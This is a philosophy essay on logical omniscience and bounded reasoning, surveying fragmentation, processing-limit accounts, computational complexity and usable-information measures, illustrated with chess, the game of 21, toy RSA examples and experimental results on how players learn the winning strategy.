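The first part of Stalnaker's defence explains how people can seem not to know necessary truths. On the possible-worlds model, there is only one necessary proposition, because all necessary truths are true in every world, and everyone believes it. But it is a contingent fact that a given sentence expresses that proposition, since its words could have meant something else. Soysal's *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience* gives the example of Ola, who does not know that 5,801 is prime. On Stalnaker's view, what she doesn't know is that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses the necessary proposition. There is a different fact of this kind for each mathematical sentence,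 so a person can know some without knowing others.

This is plainly right in some cases. Schwarz imagines walking around in a T-shirt and saying, "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit." He knows it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but he doesn't know how the Fahrenheit scale works.

Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, report Jago's objection that failing to spot a winning strategy in chess hardly seems to be a lack of linguistic knowledge. The player knows what "bishop", "check" and "win" mean. He may choose his move without using words at all, and learning more about what words mean would not help him choose a better one. Schwarz makes the same point about his own move that let his opponent mate him in two. He did not need to learn anything about words to see the danger.

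Stalnaker's strategy also allows for representations that aren't linguistic. The player might have a mental picture of the board and not know that it represents a won position. This avoids the objection about words. But whether the position is won follows from the rules and from where the picture shows each piece, and the player knows both. If he believed everything that follows from his beliefs, he would also know that the picture represents a won position.

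Stalnaker recognizes that mathematics raises the same difficulty. Suppose he knows that each axiom of a logical system expresses a necessary truth, and that the rules of inference lead only from necessary truths to necessary truths. It follows that each theorem expresses a necessary truth. If he knew everything that follows from what he knows, he would know this about every theorem, but he says he does not.

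### Beliefs in fragments

The second part of Stalnaker's defence is meant to solve this problem. He proposes that a person can be in several belief states, or fragments, at once, each of which guides what she does in certain kinds of situations. Each fragment is a set of worlds, so the beliefs within it are consistent and include all their consequences. But a conclusion that follows only from two fragments together need not be in either.

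David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, a nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true. Lewis says that the first two belonged to different fragments of his belief system and the third to both, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. When he put the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

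Stalnaker regards deduction as a way of combining fragments. A logician with some axioms in one fragment and the rest in another would miss a theorem that follows only from all of them. He would have all the information he needed but could not use it all together until he combined the fragments.

This fits Lewis and Egan's friend well. It fits the player at 10 only if the fragment that guides her move never contains both the rules and the total, or never contains different parts of the rules together.

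### Why a coherent fragment contains too much

Elga and Rayo show why a single set of credences can't represent someone who sees obvious steps but misses distant conclusions. Suppose that a sentence s₁ entails s₂, that s₂ entails s₃, and that both steps are obvious. A reasonable person should be at least as confident of s₂ as of s₁, and at least as confident of s₃ as of s₂. If Cr stands for her credence, then

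Cr(s₁) ≤ Cr(s₂) ≤ Cr(s₃),

and so Cr(s₁) ≤ Cr(s₃). If she is certain of s₁, she must be certain of s₃ as well, even if it is hard to see that s₁ entails s₃. By adding more obvious steps, one can get from s₁ to conclusions that nobody would call obvious.

They avoid this by spreading the steps across the table. A row has to respect only the logical connections among the sentences the person is attending to in that situation and simple combinations of them. One row can respect the step from s₁ to s₂ and another the step from s₂ to s₃ without any row respecting both. On their view, being competent at logic means having each obvious step somewhere in the table.

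Even this requirement can be demanding. Suppose someone is about to be dealt a card from a full deck and is thinking only of the sentences "it is an ace" and "it is a heart". If her credences in these are 4/52 and 13/52, and her credence that both are true is 1/52, then her credence that at least one is true must be exactly 16/52. Elga and Rayo credit this example to Sinan Dogramaci and say that a more realistic model would have to match what the person can do.

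Bjerring and Tang object that the steps will not stay in separate rows. People can know a rule of inference in its general form. First-year logic students learn modus ponens as a rule for any sentences "A" and "B". Suppose that one fragment contains this rule along with s₁, "if s₁, then s₂" and "if s₂, then s₃". In every world the fragment leaves open, the rule holds and both s₁ and "if s₁, then s₂" are true, so s₂ is true. By the same rule, s₃ is also true. The argument works for any number of steps, so the fragment contains everything that can be derived from those premises with that rule.

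A defender could insist that the premises and the rule are never together in one fragment. Bjerring and Tang doubt that human minds are so divided. Their doubt has little force against Elga and Rayo, because they don't claim that rows correspond to parts of the mind. A more serious objection is that such extreme fragmentation makes the theory unable to predict even easy inferences. Someone might know that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot, it has many fountains, and we would have no grounds for expecting her to conclude that it has many fountains.

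Another reply is that a person can know a rule in general without recognizing that it applies in a particular case. This happens, usually when the sentences are so complicated that their form is hard to see. But Bjerring and Tang's argument concerns someone who understands "s₂" and "if s₂, then s₃" and believes both. They ask what could stop her from seeing that the rule applies.

Elga and Rayo's best reply is probably that she isn't attending to s₃. Bjerring and Tang answer with a case where this seems implausible. Let s₃ be "s₁ and s₂", and let s₄ be "s₂, and s₁ and s₂". Anyone who is attending to s₁, s₂ and s₃ has all the parts of s₄ in mind. It would be strange if s₄ were inaccessible to her only because it is slightly longer.

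With so few sentences, though, the objection is not very serious. A person who keeps two easy steps in mind together usually sees where they lead, so the theory is not far wrong to predict that she will. The hard cases are long chains, but Elga and Rayo can say that nobody attends to every sentence in a long chain at once. They can also describe how someone works through it. As she turns to new sentences, the logical connections among them become available to her, and every row of her table takes them into account from then on. After enough steps, she can reach a conclusion that no row contained when she began.

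This defence works only if no row contains a rule in its general form, since a general rule also covers sentences the person isn't attending to. Bjerring and Tang find it ad hoc to say that people cannot have such general knowledge. One reviewer suggested that knowing a rule might instead mean usually following it, so that someone who knows "A" in one fragment and "if A, then B" in another will usually come to know "B" in a third. Bjerring and Tang reply that this needs an account of how fragments interact, and that people could still know the rule in the ordinary way as well.

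### The rules and the board in one place

It is especially hard to deny that people who play games know general rules. Someone who plays the game of 21 learns that each player may add 1 or 2, and applies this to whatever total comes up, rather than learning the legal moves for each total separately. A fragment that contains the rules and the fact that the total is 10 leaves open only worlds in which adding 2 wins, whether or not she is attending to 12, 15 and 18. In chess, a fragment that contains the rules and the position would include the fact that a player has a forced win, even one that takes 584 moves.

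Soysal argues that chess players hold the rules and the position in one fragment. Suppose Ola, who is trying to prove a theorem, starts by writing down all the axioms and rules. She says she is looking for a proof because she knows that whatever the axioms prove is true. She is doing one task in one setting, and the axioms explain what she does. Lewis acted on his belief about the street in some situations and on his belief about the railroad in others, but nothing suggests that Ola uses the axioms this way. According to Soysal, chess players also still know the rules and the position while they play. Calling every missed consequence a case of fragmentation is ad hoc, because it lacks the intuitive support of the clear cases.

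Greco and Stalnaker have replied that knowledge about sentences is itself fragmented. Someone may be able to use her information to answer what each axiom means and which rules are valid, but not be able to use the same information to answer whether a theorem is true. That is a fair description of what Ola can and cannot do, but it does not explain how her information about the axioms could be in separate fragments while she is using all the axioms to look for a proof.

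A defender could treat the player as Elga and Rayo treat the stuck puzzler, who knows how to spell "dreamt" although the row for her present task leaves that information out. Perhaps the row for choosing a move at 10 likewise leaves out part of the rules, even though the player knows them. But the player uses the rules while choosing. She doesn't consider adding 5, she thinks about how her opponent could reply, and if interrupted and asked which total wins, she would say 21. A row without the rules would explain none of this. And if the row includes the rules and the total, it also includes the win.

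Soysal keeps Stalnaker's account of what people don't know in mathematics but rejects the idea that people know everything that follows from what they know. On Soysal's account, knowing that a mathematical sentence is true requires both having the information that it is true and having an algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, for accessing it. If someone asked the person whether the sentence is true, the algorithm would reliably output "true" within some limit on time, attention and other resources. It could be a calculation or a search through memory. For belief, the algorithm need not be reliable. Soysal extends this account beyond mathematics. In a chess example, Ola and Pars both know the rules and see the same board. Ola, unlike Pars, knows that Black has a mate in three, because Ola has an efficient way to compute it.

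### Limits on processing

The view that people miss consequences because of how they process information does not require fragments. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* develops this view from a machine that Stalnaker himself described. The machine takes two whole numbers as inputs. Component A registers whether the first number is odd or even, and component B does the same for the second. Together, their states determine whether the sum is odd or even. But nothing in the machine compares the two states, so no output can depend on whether the sum is even.

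Add a component C, which takes the outputs of A and B and registers whether they differ, which they do exactly when the sum is odd. The machine can now produce one output for even sums and another for odd ones. According to *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, a system has access to information, in a given condition and for a given behavior, if it is disposed in that condition to make the behavior depend on the information. By this definition, adding C gives the machine access to whether the sum is even.

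It also shows why limited access need not involve fragments. Suppose the first number is even. Component A registers this, but only C controls what the machine does, and C gives the same output for two even numbers as for two odd ones. So the machine's output never depends on whether the first number is even. Information in a fragment would have to guide the machine in at least some situations, and this information never does.

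Stalnaker accepts part of this. The inputs to his machine also determine whether each number is prime. A single component carries this information about each number, so the machine does not have to combine anything to get it, but the machine cannot use the information without further components. He concludes that fragmentation is "one way, but not the only way" in which information can be unavailable. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* goes further and explains all limited access by how systems process representations.

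The paper's answer to Bjerring and Tang is a machine that looks for entailments between sentences of logic. It works as follows:

1. Component A receives one sentence and component B receives another.
2. Component C rewrites the first sentence again and again according to a rule of inference.
3. If C produces the second sentence within a fixed time, the machine outputs that the first entails the second, and stops.
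4. If time runs out first, the machine stops without an answer.

Given s₁ and s₂, or s₂ and s₃, the machine may finish in time. Given s₁ and s₃, it may run out of time, because it has more rewriting to do. It uses the same rule in all three cases. Its behavior does not depend on a coherent set of credences, so it can detect the two shorter entailments and still miss the longer one.

This model fits the player in the game of 21 much better. She uses the same rules in the same way whether the total is 16 or 10, but at 10 she cannot reason far enough ahead to see the end of the game. We don't have to assume that she keeps the rules and the total in separate parts of her mind.

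The same paper objects to fragments even in Lewis's case. One of his fragments contained the beliefs that Nassau Street ran east-west and that it was parallel to the railroad. A fragment contains whatever follows from the beliefs in it, so this one also contained the belief that the railroad did not run north-south. Lewis should then have acted on that belief in some situations. But someone with Lewis's beliefs might always walk north or south to see more of the railroad, and might never agree that it ran in any other direction. On the processing account, he had not yet worked out what followed from the other two beliefs.

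An access table for the entailment machine could have a row for each pair of sentences. It would correctly record which entailments the machine detects, but someone would have to run the machine on each pair to fill it in. A description of the rule and the time limit predicts the results for pairs that nobody has tried. If Elga and Rayo want their tables to explain more than single pieces of behavior, they need a similar description to decide how to divide cases into rows. A two-row table works well for the player who looks three plies ahead only because we already know how far she can look.

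Nobody chooses the components of a human reasoner. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* acknowledges that a full account would need evidence about human memory and reasoning, including how much effort different inferences take. The account would also have to specify how access relates to belief. If believing something required access to it in every situation, people would count as having too few beliefs, since Jack would not believe that his neighbor is called Beatrice Ogden. If access in just one situation were enough, they would count as having too many.

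### Belief as information that takes little work to use

Schwarz gave a rough answer in *Reasoning V (Limited Rationality)* (2004). To count as believing something, a person should be able to apply her belief state to the relevant tasks without too much computational effort. For a mathematical claim, the relevant task is usually answering a question about it. For the claim that a certain chess move is best, it is usually choosing a move in that position. Context helps determine which tasks are relevant and how much effort is too much.

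For Schwarz, this is one of seven conditions, and a person believes something if she meets enough of them to a sufficient degree. The others include that the claim is true in the worlds to which she gives relatively high credence, and that she would assent to it if asked. So the possible-worlds model still describes the information she has, but having information is no longer enough for belief.

The player at 10 has the information that adding 2 wins, but she can't use it to choose her move, and she wouldn't agree that it wins. Schwarz's conditions therefore count against saying that she believes it. At 19 she can use the information almost without effort, so she does believe that adding 2 wins. At 16 she needs a few seconds of thought, and people may reasonably disagree about whether that is too much for her to count as believing it. A chess player who moves well but can't explain her moves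 meets the condition about choosing a move but may fail the one about assent.

Schwarz also argues that fragments are a poor explanation of many everyday mistakes. People are more likely to act against their beliefs when tired, drunk, upset or short of time. It would be strange if their beliefs split into fragments each time and rejoined afterwards. It is more natural to say that they keep the same beliefs but become worse at applying them. Creatures could also differ greatly in which beliefs they find easy to apply. Schwarz imagines a Martian who can instantly solve hard mathematical problems but needs hours of concentration to decide which limbs to move. He would still credit the Martian with beliefs and desires, unless the Martian and others like him never managed to act on them.

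In his 2026 post, Schwarz prefers fragments to impossible worlds, because fragments at least treat the missed mate as a problem of access. But he finds them too crude, because the models of fragmentation he knows do not explain why a person can typically put together two or three pieces of information and act on the result, but fails with seven or eight.

He thinks we need a model of how people store information, how they retrieve it, and how this affects their choices. The model has to cover more than how people combine pieces of information. People often need information in a different form from the one they stored it in, and converting it may be too hard. Or they may have no good way to find the relevant part, like a hacker trying to find whose number he has in an ordinary phone book, which is sorted by name. A good model would allow for these failures without assuming that everything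 in memory is a sentence, and ideally without depending on the details of how any particular mind works.

Schwarz is not sure that such a model is possible. People's failures to use what they know may depend on so many details of how their minds work that no simple theory of belief could predict them. The player in the game of 21 is an unusually easy case because a single number, the number of plies she can look ahead, predicts most of what she will miss. A chess player may see a mate in five if it follows a familiar pattern but miss a mate in two if it starts with a strange-looking move, so no single number would predict most of what he will miss.

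## Can the cost of computing define what information is usable?

Schwarz ties belief to how much work it takes to use information, but he doesn't say how to measure that work. Complexity theorists measure it by counting the steps a procedure takes and asking how fast this number grows as problems get larger. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that their results are relevant to what people know. On his view, knowing something often means having a procedure that gives the answer in a reasonable amount of time.

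### Knowing as having a fast procedure

Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes about n² steps. The fastest known method for splitting an n-digit number into prime factors takes roughly 2^(∛n) steps. Theorists call a procedure efficient if its number of steps grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n. School multiplication is efficient in this sense, but the factoring method is not, because its number of steps eventually outgrows every fixed power of n.

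Aaronson thinks people already rely on this distinction when they talk about knowledge. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1, which has about 13 million digits. One could write a program that is certain to find the next prime after it, but nobody would call that next prime known. Aaronson's reason is that we have an efficient way to write out the first number's digits but no provably efficient way to write out the second's. He adds that a proof of Cramér's conjecture, which limits the gaps between neighboring primes, would make the second number "known" by this standard. This would be true even if nobody had worked out its digits.

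To know Spanish is to be able to answer a whole range of questions, and Aaronson considers this kind of knowledge more basic than knowledge of single facts. A four-year-old who has never heard that addition is commutative won't expect a stack of books to get taller if someone shuffles them. Aaronson describes her as having a procedure that returns "true" for any claim of the form x + y = y + x. The same idea explains why someone can know that 43 × 37 is 1591 without knowing the factors of 1591, because she has a fast procedure for multiplying but none for factoring.

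Hintikka's logic made people omniscient because it credited them with everything that follows from what they know. Crediting them with every procedure they can build from basic ones need not make them omniscient. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed some functions that anyone should count as efficiently computable, such as addition and multiplication, and some ways to build new ones, such as applying one function to the result of another. The functions one can build this way are exactly those computable in polynomial time. So an agent could have all of these procedures and still have no efficient way to play perfect chess on boards of every size, because theorists have proved that none exists.

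### Knowing what one's own procedure answers

In 1994 Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi built a procedure into the definition of knowledge. According to *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, an agent algorithmically knows p if her procedure says "Yes" when asked about p. In Halpern and Pucella's notation, where K p means that she knows p and A is her procedure,

K p if and only if A(p) = "Yes".

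The procedure can also answer "No" or "?". It is sound if it answers "Yes" only when p is true in every world she leaves open, and "No" only when p is false in at least one of them. A sound procedure may answer "?" in any case.

The player who looks three plies ahead in the game of 21 has a sound procedure. When asked whether adding 2 wins, it returns "Yes" at 16 and "?" at 10, so she knows the answer only at 16. Most chess players also judge positions by general impressions, which are sometimes wrong. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* extends the approach to randomized procedures that may give a wrong answer. Because these are not sound, a "Yes" from one looks more like belief than knowledge.

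The definition doesn't limit how much computation the procedure can use. It also has the same weakness as a model that allows every impossible world, because for any finite list of sentences, some procedure outputs "Yes" for exactly those sentences. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* describes a more restricted version, in which the agent uses the procedure to try to derive p from her observations with her own rules of inference. Her knowledge is "feasible" if the procedure is efficient, for example running in polynomial time.

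A polynomial-time bound adds the limit on effort that Konolige's deduction model lacked, but it is too loose for small games. A player who works backwards from 21 needs only a few steps for each total, so the number of steps grows in proportion to the target. If polynomial time were the only limit, the player would know the solution to the whole game.

### Testing a theory for omniscience

Artemov and Kuznets (2009), in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, use complexity to test whether a theory of knowledge avoids logical omniscience. A theory passes if, for every statement of the form "she knows p" that it makes true in all circumstances, one can find a proof of p in a number of steps polynomial in the length of that statement. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical Omniscience as Infeasibility*, explain why the test has to involve a quantity. Almost any complex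 inference consists of simple steps, so a theory that only sorts steps into allowed and forbidden ones faces Bjerring's dilemma between omniscience and incompetence.

The major modal logics of knowledge and belief, which descend from Hintikka's, fail the test. They imply that people know or believe every theorem, and "she knows p" is barely longer than p, even when the shortest proof of p is enormous. Justification logics pass because their statements have the form "t is a justification for p", where t spells out the reasoning. A long proof needs a long t, so the statement gets longer as the proof does.

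In the game of 21, the statement "she knows that adding 2 wins" is equally short whether the total is 16 or 10. Including the justification shows the difference in difficulty, because the statement is then longer at 10, where it has to cover leaving 12 and 15 as well as 18. But this doesn't show which justifications a particular player has worked out, so we still need other evidence to say what she knows.

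### Getting a secret out of a machine

Cryptographers need to say when a machine knows a secret, and they can't assume that its memory holds the secret in readable form. In *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich (1992) credit the basic notion to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and offer a new definition because they find the usual ones unsatisfactory. The central idea is that a machine knows a secret if an efficient procedure, called an extractor, can use the machine to obtain the secret.

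A standard kind of example works with small numbers. All arithmetic is modulo 77, meaning that one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 77. The public number is 23, and the secret is a number whose square leaves the remainder 23. One such number is 10, since 100 − 77 = 23. A machine can convince someone that it knows the secret without revealing it:

1. The machine picks a random number, say 6, and announces its square, 36.
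2. The questioner asks either for the number itself or for the number times the secret.
3. The machine answers 6 or 60, and the questioner checks the answer by squaring it.

Either answer alone reveals nothing about the secret. A machine that doesn't know the secret can prepare for one of the questions but not both, so it will fail about half the time, and over many rounds the questioner will catch it. The extractor runs the machine until it announces 36, asks the first question, then resets the machine to that same point and asks the second. Dividing one answer, 60, by the other, 6, gives the secret.

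An observer can treat a game player in much the same way. If a player adds 2 at 16, the observer can let her answer one reply, take the moves back, and try the other reply. If she wins both times, the observer has obtained the whole winning strategy from her.

The extractor has to be efficient, since otherwise it could compute the secret without using the machine. Aaronson makes a similar point about the claim that a waterfall computes chess moves, which relies on labeling the waterfall's states so that they encode a chess program. Getting a move from the waterfall would require translating the chess position into a state of the water and translating the result back. Aaronson conjectures that any procedure for doing this could find equally good moves without the waterfall. For the same reason, extraction shows little about a player at 16 if the observer can easily work out the win alone.

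### Measuring usable information in bits

Each of these definitions gives a yes-or-no verdict. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure instead how much a limited reader can learn from something she sees. They define the usable information that X carries about Y as

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

Here Y is what the reader wants to predict, X is what she sees, and ∅ means that she sees nothing. V is the set of predictors she may use. A predictor takes X or ∅ and gives a probability to each possible value of Y. If it gives the true value probability P, its surprise is −log₂ P bits, which is 0 bits if P is 1, 1 bit if P is 1/2, and 2 bits if P is 1/4. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise that predictors in V can achieve with X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest they can achieve without it. Usable information is how much seeing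 X reduces this lowest average surprise.

Xu and colleagues require that a reader can always ignore X and still make any forecast she could have made after seeing it. This guarantees that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, the formula gives mutual information, as defined in Claude Shannon's classical theory, which ignores how much computing is needed.

Suppose someone picks one of the totals 10, 11, 13, 14, 16, 17, 19 and 20 at random, and Y is the winning move. Adding 2 wins at four of these totals and adding 1 wins at the other four, so without seeing the total, the best forecast is 1/2 for each move, and H_V(Y|∅) is 1 bit. A player who looks three plies ahead can find the winning move at the four highest totals, where her surprise is 0. At the other four, she can't see the end of the game and has to make the same forecast for all four, so her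 surprise is 1 bit. Her average surprise is therefore half a bit. The total gives her half a bit of usable information about the winning move, while it gives a perfect reasoner a full bit.

An average may not show how much she learns at any one total. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a pointwise version of the measure, which compares the surprise with and without X in a single case. For this player, the pointwise information is 1 bit at 16 and 0 at 10. It can also be negative. If a chess player glances at a position and lowers the probability he gives the winning move from 1/2 to 1/4, the pointwise information from the glance is −1 bit.

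The measure has a practical advantage if an attributer knows which predictors V should include. Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate usable information from examples, and for many kinds of predictor the error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples.

### A message that the reader has but cannot read

Xu and colleagues illustrate the measure with RSA, a widely used encryption method. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it requires a private key, which one can compute from the prime factors of a number in the public key.

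In a small example, the public key consists of 1591 and 5, though real use requires a number far larger than 1591. The sender encrypts a number below 1591 by raising it to the fifth power and keeping the remainder after dividing by 1591. The fifth power of 12 is 248,832, which leaves 636. No other number below 1591 encrypts to 636, so the public key and the ciphertext (the encrypted message) determine that the message was 12. Someone who knows that 1591 is 37 × 43 can work out that raising 636 to the power of 101 and taking the remainder gives 12. The number 101 works because 5 × 101 is one more than a multiple of both 36 (37 − 1) and 42 (43 − 1).

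Anyone can find the factors of 1591 by trial and error. The numbers in standard RSA keys have 617 digits. Infobae's *Rumores de un avance clave de la Inteligencia Artificial en criptografía* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer used the company's Claude model to factor a 270-digit number in September 2026.

Now suppose the message is "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the sender adds random digits before encrypting it. (Without these digits, a reader could encrypt both words with the public key and see which result matched the ciphertext.) Let X be the public key and the ciphertext, and Y the message. Before seeing X, any reader's surprise is 1 bit. An unlimited reader can decrypt the message, so her surprise falls to 0, and X gives her 1 bit. If the encryption is as strong as cryptographers believe, a reader with ordinary computing power can hardly do better than guess, so her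 surprise stays close to 1 bit and X gives her almost no usable information.

If someone else decrypts the message and hands her the result, she reads "yes" and her surprise is 0. The decryption has raised her usable information from almost nothing to 1 bit. This can't happen on Shannon's measure, because a theorem called the data processing inequality states that computing on X never increases the information it carries about Y. The theorem holds because Shannon's measure already counts everything that any computation on X could reveal about Y. Xu and colleagues count only what the predictors in V can get from X. If V included a predictor that decrypts the message and then reads it, decrypting the message for her would add nothing.

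Deduction similarly lets a chess player use what a position implies, though the position stays the same. Usable information also depends on direction, as in the factoring example. A reader with ordinary computing power can get nearly all the information about a product from its two prime factors, but if the primes are large, she gets almost no usable information about them from the product.

### Other measures for limited observers

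*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the measure to learning systems. A representation that encodes Y in a highly nonlinear form may have high total information about Y but low usable information. Similarly, a phone book sorted by name contains the owner of each listed number, but someone who has only a number can't easily find its owner.

*Computational relative entropy* (2025) extends the approach to telling quantum states apart. Relative entropy measures how different two states are. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some pairs of states have infinite relative entropy for an observer with unlimited computing power but zero for one with limited computing power.

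*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) divides what an observer with limited computing power finds in data into two parts. Time-bounded entropy measures what looks random to the observer, and epiplexity measures the structure the observer can learn. Computation can increase both. For example, a grid of cells that change according to a simple rule can produce patterns called gliders, which keep their shape as they move. An unlimited observer could predict the grid by applying the rule, but a limited one does better to learn which patterns occur and how they behave, so it may learn more structure than the rule itself contains. Chess seems to be a similar case. Its rules fit on a page, but players who can't calculate to the end of the game learn a great deal about pins, passed pawns and weak squares.

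### Knowledge with a price

Logicians have also begun to account for the resources needed to gain knowledge. *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) presents a logic in which the formula F_a p means that evidence for p is available to someone who can spend the resource a. The resource can be time, memory, energy or money. In one example, an observer spends time watching a device output a sequence of zeros and ones. In another, a robot uses up its battery as it explores a network of places.

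If one resource is enough to establish p and another is enough to establish q, the two together are enough to establish "p and q", but how they combine depends on the case. An observer who learns p after three seconds and q after four has learned both after four seconds. A robot that needs three units of battery to establish p and four to establish q may need seven for both. Jago's fan model did not capture this distinction in the case of the player with two boards.

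However, the logic assigns a cost to evidence but not to reasoning from it. One of its rules is that any resource that is enough to obtain a piece of evidence is also enough to obtain anything weaker. Suppose a player who knows the rules spends a second looking at the scoreboard and learns that the total is 10. Adding 2 wins whenever the rules hold and the total is 10, so according to the logic, that second is also enough to learn the winning move. Majer and colleagues don't assume that logical truths cost nothing, and they mention hard mathematical proofs as a reason. But their model represents every logical truth by the same set of states, so a hard theorem costs exactly as much as "p or not p". Their logic suits robots and sensors much better than it suits a player who has to work out the winning move from a total of 10.

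### One board of fixed size

Results about how a problem's difficulty grows with its size don't settle what is feasible at one particular size. Theorists have proved that no polynomial-time procedure plays perfect chess on boards of every size. But Aaronson points out that perfect play on the ordinary 8 by 8 board would take something like 10^60 steps, a fixed number and so trivially polynomial. Complexity theory therefore doesn't strictly imply that anyone who knows the rules will fail to play perfectly. His answer is that growth rates have usually been a good guide to what people can compute in practice, and that we should trust them until a case proves otherwise.

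This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it can fail badly. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* (2026) describes a hypothetical procedure that factors n-bit numbers in n^10 steps. The procedure would be polynomial, but a machine performing 10^18 steps per second would need about 41 million years to factor a standard 2,048-bit key. There is also a real example. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind two newer encryption standards. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reports that the algorithm is faster than earlier methods for very large keys but much slower for keys of the size people use.

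Counting the steps needed to answer a single question, rather than their growth rate, doesn't show whether the answer is usable, because for any single question some short program immediately prints the right answer. One of three very short programs gives the value of the starting position in chess, though nobody has proved which. The measure of Xu and colleagues has the same problem. If Y is the value of that one position, V contains a predictor that gives probability 1 to the truth without any input. H_V(Y|∅) is then 0, so there is no uncertainty for usable information to reduce. The measure is informative only over a range of positions with different answers.

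Aaronson judges a procedure by a whole family of questions for this reason, but one question can belong to many families. His example is whether 432,150 is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself. This is hard for people as a question about large numbers in general but easy as a question about large numbers that end in 0. He concludes that someone can answer the question if she has a fast procedure for some family of questions and recognizes that this question belongs to that family. A chess player who has learned a mating pattern may likewise miss the mate because he doesn't recognize the pattern on the board.

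### Procedures that the player does not have

In the game of 21, the rule of leaving a multiple of 3 takes one easy calculation. If V contained every predictor that an adult could apply in five seconds, it would include this rule, and the total would give every adult a full bit of usable information about the winning move. But the player at 10 has never heard of the rule, and she misses the win. The total gives her only half a bit, and to produce that figure, V must contain only forecasts based on looking three plies ahead. The attributer must learn this by watching her play, because the amount of computing a procedure takes doesn't determine whether she has it.

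Encryption raises the same problem for everyone. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. In late November 2026, rumors spread that an AI company had found a fast way to do it, but *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the paper Anthropic then released did not concern RSA. If a fast method exists that nobody has found, and V contains all efficient predictors, then every message encrypted with RSA has carried usable information to people who could not read it.

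Aaronson accepts that someone can have a latent ability to compute something without knowing it, because they don't know a suitable procedure or don't realize that a procedure they know would answer the question. He thinks complexity theory is still far from a satisfactory account of knowledge in general. It does explain some failures, since nobody can use a fast procedure that doesn't exist. The amount of computation a problem requires can therefore help us judge what a person could not have worked out, but it is a much weaker guide to what they have worked out, or would if asked.

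Even when a player has the right procedure and enough time to use it, she may not believe the answer it would give. Suppose she remembers the totals worth leaving when each player may add up to 3 (17, 13, 9 and so on) and wrongly thinks they apply to the ordinary game. At 16 she adds 1 at once, confident that leaving 17 wins. She could have found in a few seconds that adding 2 wins, so the information was usable by any of these measures that allows looking a few plies ahead, even though she believed that adding 1 wins.

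## What do experiments show about players who know the rules and miss the win?

Economists have watched hundreds of people play games like the one played by the fictional player who looks three plies ahead. Anyone can learn the rules in a minute, and the experimenter knows the right move at every total.

For *Epiphany in the Game of 21*, the economists Martin Dufwenberg, Ramya Sundaram and David Butler had 42 people play five rounds of the game of 21 and then five rounds of a short version that ends at 6. Another 30 people played the short version first. The second player can always force a win by leaving a multiple of 3 at every turn. According to *How and when we develop our strategic reasoning* (2021), second players did this in 49 of 179 games of 21, or 27%. In the first round, only 2 of the 20 second players who had not yet seen the short version did so.

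A perfect game takes seven correct choices. A player who looks three plies ahead will find the last two but has to guess the other five, each between two options, so she would play perfectly about once in 32 games. Luck could therefore explain the 2 perfect games out of 20, but not the 49 out of 179. Most of the second players who played perfectly had probably worked out more than a player can by looking three plies ahead.

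Players who had started with the short version played the game of 21 perfectly 37% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. Dufwenberg and his colleagues distinguish two "epiphanies": realizing that the game may have a solution a person can work out, and finding that solution. Beginners may therefore lack the belief that the game might be solvable, as well as the solution. Someone who thinks the early moves don't matter has no reason to think hard about them.

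### How people learn the answer

Gneezy and colleagues followed the learning more closely. In their game, a marker starts at 1, players take turns moving it forward by 1, 2 or 3, and whoever reaches 15 wins. A player who moves the marker to 3, 7 or 11 can force a win. Seventy-two people played 20 rounds in fixed pairs, and whoever won more rounds received $20.

| Marker is at | Position to leave | Plies needed to see the win | Wrong moves, rounds 1–10 | Wrong moves, rounds 11–20 |
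|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 13 or 14 | 15 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 8, 9 or 10 | 11 | 3 | 9% | 0.7% |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 7 | 5 | 34% | 4% |
| 1 or 2 | 3 | 7 | 52% | 12% |

A player moving at random from any of the first ten positions would make a mistake two times in three. Players who always looked exactly three plies ahead would do equally badly whether the win was five plies away or seven. The actual players did better at five because they learned the strategy in stages, starting from the end. Once a player knows that leaving 11 wins, they can treat 11 as the target instead of 15, and the win by leaving 7 is then only three plies away. On average, players stopped making mistakes at 8, 9 or 10 after the first or second round, and at 1 or 2 after about the eighth. In the final round, the 72 players made one mistake in 145 moves in total, and afterwards all of them could describe the winning strategy.

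In Jago's fan model, this learning adds conclusions to the player's minimal beliefs, so fewer steps remain. But the response times suggest that people did not simply rely on the stored conclusions. After their last mistakes, they still took an average of 4.0 seconds to move from 12, 13 or 14, 6.6 seconds from 8, 9 or 10, and 8.2 seconds from 7. They seem to have gone through the rest of the game again each time. They may well have already believed the conclusion and wanted to check it, so a slow answer does not show that someone lacks a belief.

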